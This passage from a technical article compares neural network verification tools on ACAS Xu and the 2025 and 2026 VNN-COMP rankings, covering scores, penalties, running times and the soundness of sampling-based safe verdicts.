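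For ordinary networks, the paper compares NNV3 only with the AI Verification Library from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB. The tests used 20 problems for property 3 of ACAS Xu and 20 for property 4. The library's interval bounds proved none of them. NNV3's star-set enclosure proved 10 for property 3 and 9 for property 4, in less than a second on average. Its exact method proved 8 and 9 and timed out after 900 seconds on another 9 and 8, so it proved slightly fewer than the enclosure within the time limit.

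Those timeouts are surprising, since the 2020 version finished property 3 on all 45 networks in a total of 1,371 seconds. The new paper doesn't explain the difference. Bak and colleagues' optimised star-set program also finished all of its ACAS Xu problems.

On a small residual network, the library and NNV3 both proved all 25 images robust at every disturbance size. The library, which used DeepPoly here, always took about 10 seconds. NNV3, which used star sets, took 6 seconds at the smallest disturbance and 35 at the largest, which was eight times as big. Star sets take longer on larger input sets because more neurons become unstable and each unstable neuron enlarges the LPs, while DeepPoly keeps two bounds per neuron whether or not the neuron is stable.

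### Rankings in the verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares many more tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, then add up each tool's scores across the benchmarks.

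*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools and is the source of the 2025 places below. The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Main method | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
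| Vibecheck | several, including star sets and zonotopes | not entered | 2 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | logical search with enclosures | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | star sets | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 |
| n2v | star sets | not entered | 8 | 984.5 |
| nnenum | star sets | 6 | 11 | 489.3 |

Bound propagation, the winning method in both years, works like DeepPoly and never builds the reachable set. It bounds an output by replacing each neuron with its linear bound in terms of the previous layer, working backwards until only the inputs remain. In the two-neuron example, the upper bound on each output is h ≤ y/2 + 1, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = α₁ + 2, which is at most 3, the same bound the zonotope gave. α,β-CROWN improves on this by optimising the slopes of the bounds, and it splits on neurons or inputs when the bounds are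 too loose. Most of the computation is matrix operations, which suit a GPU.

The ranking shows which complete programs solve the most problems within the time limits. It is much weaker evidence about set representations, partly because several of the programs mix them. nnenum tries rougher enclosures before exact star sets. Vibecheck combines star sets, zonotopes, bound propagation and integer programming with a GPU-based search. Researchers at Stony Brook University entered both tools. They built Vibecheck in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it scored more than four times as much as nnenum.

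A tool's ranking also depends on how many benchmarks it can handle. On the 13 benchmarks where CORA scored in 2026, it earned 1,055.5 points to NNV's 922.9, but NNV finished ahead overall because it also earned points on seven other benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the ranking too. Participants vote on the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them jointly with other researchers.

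On safenlp, the sentence-classification benchmark, nnenum solved 841 of 1,080 problems, but 54 penalties reduced its score to 2.9 out of 100. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on the same benchmark and would have finished third instead of fourth without them. Ladner and colleagues count a missing counterexample as an incorrect result, so a penalty doesn't necessarily mean the tool called an unsafe network safe.

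### Proofs without the counterexamples

Many points come from finding counterexamples, which a tool can do by sampling or following gradients without computing any set. On the cora benchmark of image classifiers, nnenum and CORA each proved the property in 21 problems. But CORA found 119 counterexamples and nnenum found one, so CORA scored 92.1 and nnenum scored 14.5. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that combines a gradient attack with bound propagation, scored 96.7.

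Counting only the problems that each tool declared safe gives a better comparison. A dash means Ladner and colleagues list no result for the tool.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 5 | 139 | 139 | 137 | 130 | 139 |
| linearizenn | 4 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| tllverifybench | 2 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 8 | 3 |
| sat-relu | 2 to 100 | 50 | 39 | 50 | 0 | 3 |
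| safenlp | 30 | 418 | 387 | 258 | 254 | 262 |
| collins-rul-cnn | 400 to 800 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| cora | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| malbeware | about 4,000 | 121 | 118 | 116 | 119 | 79 |
| metaroom | 5,376 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 92 | 50 |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 127 | 88 | – | 93 | – |
| tinyimagenet | 9,408 | 139 | 75 | – | 80 | – |

nnenum, CORA and NNV proved similar numbers of safenlp problems, within eight of each other, even though their scores range from 2.9 to 83.2. The two star-set tools often differ more from each other than from the zonotope tools, and the set representation alone can't explain this pattern. On metaroom, for instance, NNV proved 92 problems and nnenum 50, while the two zonotope tools proved 93 and 90.

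The zonotope tools clearly lead on tllverifybench and sat-relu. The tllverifybench networks have only two inputs, which is ideal for a method that splits the input set, though the largest contain millions of weights. The sat-relu benchmark encodes logical formulas as networks, and CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable ones but received one penalty.

Some of NNV's safe verdicts may not be proofs. On networks too large for star sets alone, NNV can use a statistical method called conformal inference, which builds a star set from sampled outputs. Tumlin and colleagues explain that this set may leave out the outputs of some inputs. In their experiment, the method guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the set contains a random input's output with a probability of at least 99.9%, so a rare unsafe input can still exist. The competition results don't show which verdicts rely on this method, which makes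 NNV's lead over PyRAT on cifar100 and tinyimagenet hard to interpret. SobolBox relies entirely on sampling and optimising outputs. It received full marks on linearizenn and tllverifybench, although its developer calls its safe verdicts unsound.

For convolutional networks, NNV and nnenum use ImageStars, which are star sets whose centre and generators are images. In 2020, Tran and colleagues reported that ImageStars could analyse the robustness of VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters. The 2026 competition included 18 problems on VGG16, in which between one and all 150,528 of the pixel values may change. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. NNV and nnenum also entered, but neither appears in the results, which omit tools that timed out on every problem. On OVAL21, a benchmark of 30 problems on smaller convolutional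 networks, Tumlin and colleagues found ten counterexamples but no proofs with the star-set enclosure.

### Running times on ACAS Xu

On ACAS Xu, star sets remain competitive. nnenum proved all 139 safe problems, and on properties 3 and 4 it was usually the fastest tool, often finishing in under half a second. It ran on a 64-core processor, while the tools it beat mostly used a GPU. NNV, the other established star-set tool, took about 18 seconds on nearly all of these problems regardless of difficulty, which suggests a fixed overhead outside the reachability computation.

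A larger input set can reverse the order. The times below, in seconds, are for two properties that both hold on network 2-9. Property 1 has the larger input set.

| Tool | Property 3 | Property 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.02 | 77.5 |
| CORA | 0.21 | 6.6 |
| PyRAT | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| NNV | 18.0 | 35.0 |

CORA proved all but two of the 139 safe problems within the 116-second limit. The exceptions were property 2 on network 3-3, which nnenum proved in 67 seconds, and property 6, which nnenum proved in 36 seconds. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT also proved both, each taking about 13 seconds on property 2.
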